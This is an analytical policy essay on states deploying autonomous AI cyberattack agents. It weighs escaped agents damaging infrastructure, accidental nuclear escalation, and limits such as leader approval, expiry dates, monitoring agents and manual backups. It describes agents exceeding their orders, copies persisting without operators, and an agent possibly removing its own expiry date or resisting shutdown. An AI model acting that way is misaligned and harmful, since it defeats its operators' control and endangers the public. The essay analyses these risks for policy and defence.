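The argument also depends on how much damage an escaped agent could do. Dubber and Lazar cite WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017 that caused more than $14 billion in damage though neither could adapt. Most of that damage came from disabled computers and lost business. Destroying physical equipment is harder, since many plants have mechanical protections, such as pressure relief valves, that software cannot override. A temporary shutdown of many plants at once is more likely. It could take weeks to repair and could kill people if hospitals lost power or water.

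Dubber and Lazar criticise other accounts of losing control of AI for relying on a series of uncertain steps, but theirs does too. It has at least four: a state aims an agent at infrastructure, the state loses control of it, the agent's copies survive, and they do enormous damage. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the overall chance would be 41%. At 50% each, it would be 6%. Nobody knows the real figures, but even 6% would be too high for a disaster of this size.

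The argument could work without a dead hand, which would be the most dangerous design. A dead hand has to work when its owner can't reach it, so the owner couldn't call it back after a false alarm, such as a damaged undersea cable that looked like the start of an attack. There is no public evidence that any state has built a dead hand of this kind.

### Accidental escalation

The HACCA report considers loss of control unlikely with early systems, because an escaped agent would have to pay for its own computing, keep to its objectives and resist everyone trying to shut it down, including its former operator. The report still recommends preparing for loss of control, since there may be little warning before agents can sustain themselves.

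Just Security calls accidental nuclear escalation "perhaps the most consequential risk". During a crisis, one nuclear power might send an agent to disrupt another's ordinary military communications. If those communications run through satellites that also carry nuclear warnings or orders, the second country's commanders could lose contact with part of their nuclear forces. They couldn't tell whether this was an accident or preparation for a first strike, and they might feel pressure to launch their missiles before losing them.

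Cyberattacks between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation. No government treated NotPetya as a reason for war, despite the damage it caused. States have usually had time to talk, and people have been able to pause an operation that was going wrong. Agents would make attacks on military systems more frequent, and they can fail in ways that operators don't yet understand well.

The two arguments need different premises:

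| Premise | Needed for the catastrophe Dubber and Lazar describe? | Needed for accidental nuclear escalation? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| States use agents against important systems | Yes, civilian infrastructure | Yes, military systems | Programmes exist, but most targets are secret |
| An agent goes beyond its orders | Yes | No, a rival can misread an attack that follows its orders | The attack on Hugging Face |
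| Copies survive without an operator | Yes | No | No public case |
| The agent causes enormous direct damage | Yes | No | Worms have cost billions; physical destruction is rare |
| Nuclear and ordinary military systems share equipment | No | Yes | Documented in the United States |
| Leaders have only minutes to decide | No | Yes | True of a missile attack; most cyber incidents allow more time |

Accidental escalation requires fewer new abilities, so it could happen sooner. It could happen even if an agent does exactly what it was told. But it also requires a crisis between nuclear powers, and leaders who believe the worst explanation for what the agent did. American commanders have judged the cyber threat to their nuclear command system to be fairly small, because much of the equipment is old and poorly connected. The danger will grow if modernisation connects more of it to other networks.

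### What would a state lose by holding back?

States have the strongest case for using these agents against criminals. CSIS cites estimates that cybercrime costs the United States more than $20 billion a year. Criminals can replace a server soon after the police seize it, so governments need to work quickly and on a large scale, which agents do well. Most of this work does not require dangerous designs, since an agent can freeze a wallet or take down a fraudulent website without spreading copies of itself.

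A state that refused to use attack agents while its rivals used them would gather less intelligence and have fewer options in a war. It could still protect its hospitals and power stations, because that requires repairs and defensive agents rather than attack agents. The military loss may also be modest. According to Bateman, conventional weapons did "multiple orders of magnitude" more damage in Ukraine than cyberattacks did. Agents could narrow that gap, because it was partly due to a shortage of skilled operators.

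Defenders need to know how attack agents behave, and a government can find out without using them against anyone, by building some and testing them on an isolated network. The tests have to be better isolated than OpenAI's were in July 2026, especially if the agents are trained to attack military systems.

### Which limits could work?

A ban would have the widest effect, but Dubber and Lazar doubt that it would succeed, as does Just Security. Inspectors would find an agent harder to detect than a uranium plant, because it is software and even the first HACCAs might need no more than a few hundred processors. A state that revealed its agent's exploits to prove compliance would also make them useless, since rivals could fix the flaws they rely on. Dubber and Lazar add that a ban could make defenders complacent.

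A less ambitious proposal would require a country's top leaders to approve the most dangerous operations, with a written risk assessment for each. The United States already requires presidential approval for covert action. Foreign governments couldn't verify that the rule was being followed, though a committee of the national legislature could do so in secret. Rivals might adopt the rule anyway, because few leaders want a war started by software that an official launched without their approval. The approval should name the target, since an agent given only a broad aim would choose its own target.

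Nonbinding United Nations agreements already call on states not to attack civilian infrastructure. Violations are hard to establish, because other countries can see a blackout but may not be able to prove who caused it, and hidden access for spying looks much like preparation for sabotage. Rival states also have a poor record of following these norms. At the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia disrupted the Viasat satellite network, and the company had to send its customers tens of thousands of new modems. Extending the norms to agents would do little to prevent an attack, but it would make it easier for countries to agree on sanctions afterward.

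A promise to keep agents out of nuclear command systems has better prospects, because every nuclear power is safer if its rivals don't mistakenly fear a first strike. But outsiders could not verify the promise, and spies have strong reasons to want access to these systems. Even a state that intends to keep its promise may not know which of a rival's networks are connected to nuclear forces, since the rival keeps this secret. To be safe, the state would have to keep its agents out of most military communications and early-warning systems. Armed forces would resist this because those systems are some of the most useful targets in a war.

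Fail-safe mechanisms are meant to let an operator stop an agent that misbehaves. But a military agent has to resist being shut down by the enemy, who could use the shutdown code if they stole it. The HACCA report suggests giving a second agent the power to watch the first and end the operation. A simpler method is an expiry date. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had one and erased itself in 2012. An expiry date needs no signal from the operator, so it would stop an agent that had lost contact, whereas a dead hand would respond to lost contact by attacking. A sufficiently capable agent might be able to remove the expiry date, and nobody has shown that any fail-safe mechanism would be reliable. A state can't prove to a rival that it uses one without revealing how to switch off its agents, but it still has reason to want one, so that it can stop its own agents if they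 misbehave.

Dubber and Lazar want states to protect their agents from theft and not to give them to proxies, who may be careless, so that the agents don't spread to other groups. They cite the Shadow Brokers, a group that published attack tools developed by the National Security Agency. The tools then spread quickly among criminals. Each government can enforce these limits on itself but can't easily check whether its rivals do the same, and some rivals use proxies precisely because they can deny responsibility. Companies in the American programme for private firms, unlike criminal proxies, must pass vetting and follow government orders, but if they use attack agents, thieves will have more places to steal them from.

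Non-digital backups avoid both problems, because they work whether or not a rival cooperates and don't need to be verified under a treaty. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual controls for water and power systems, paper copies of essential records, and recovery plans that don't depend on the affected network. They also want operators to separate their networks so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the next. These measures also help against criminals and ordinary breakdowns. But they cost money and staff have to practise using them, so governments would have to pay for them at many small utilities. A country that can run its water supply by hand is also harder to blackmail, which weakens the main reason for attacking the supply with an agent.
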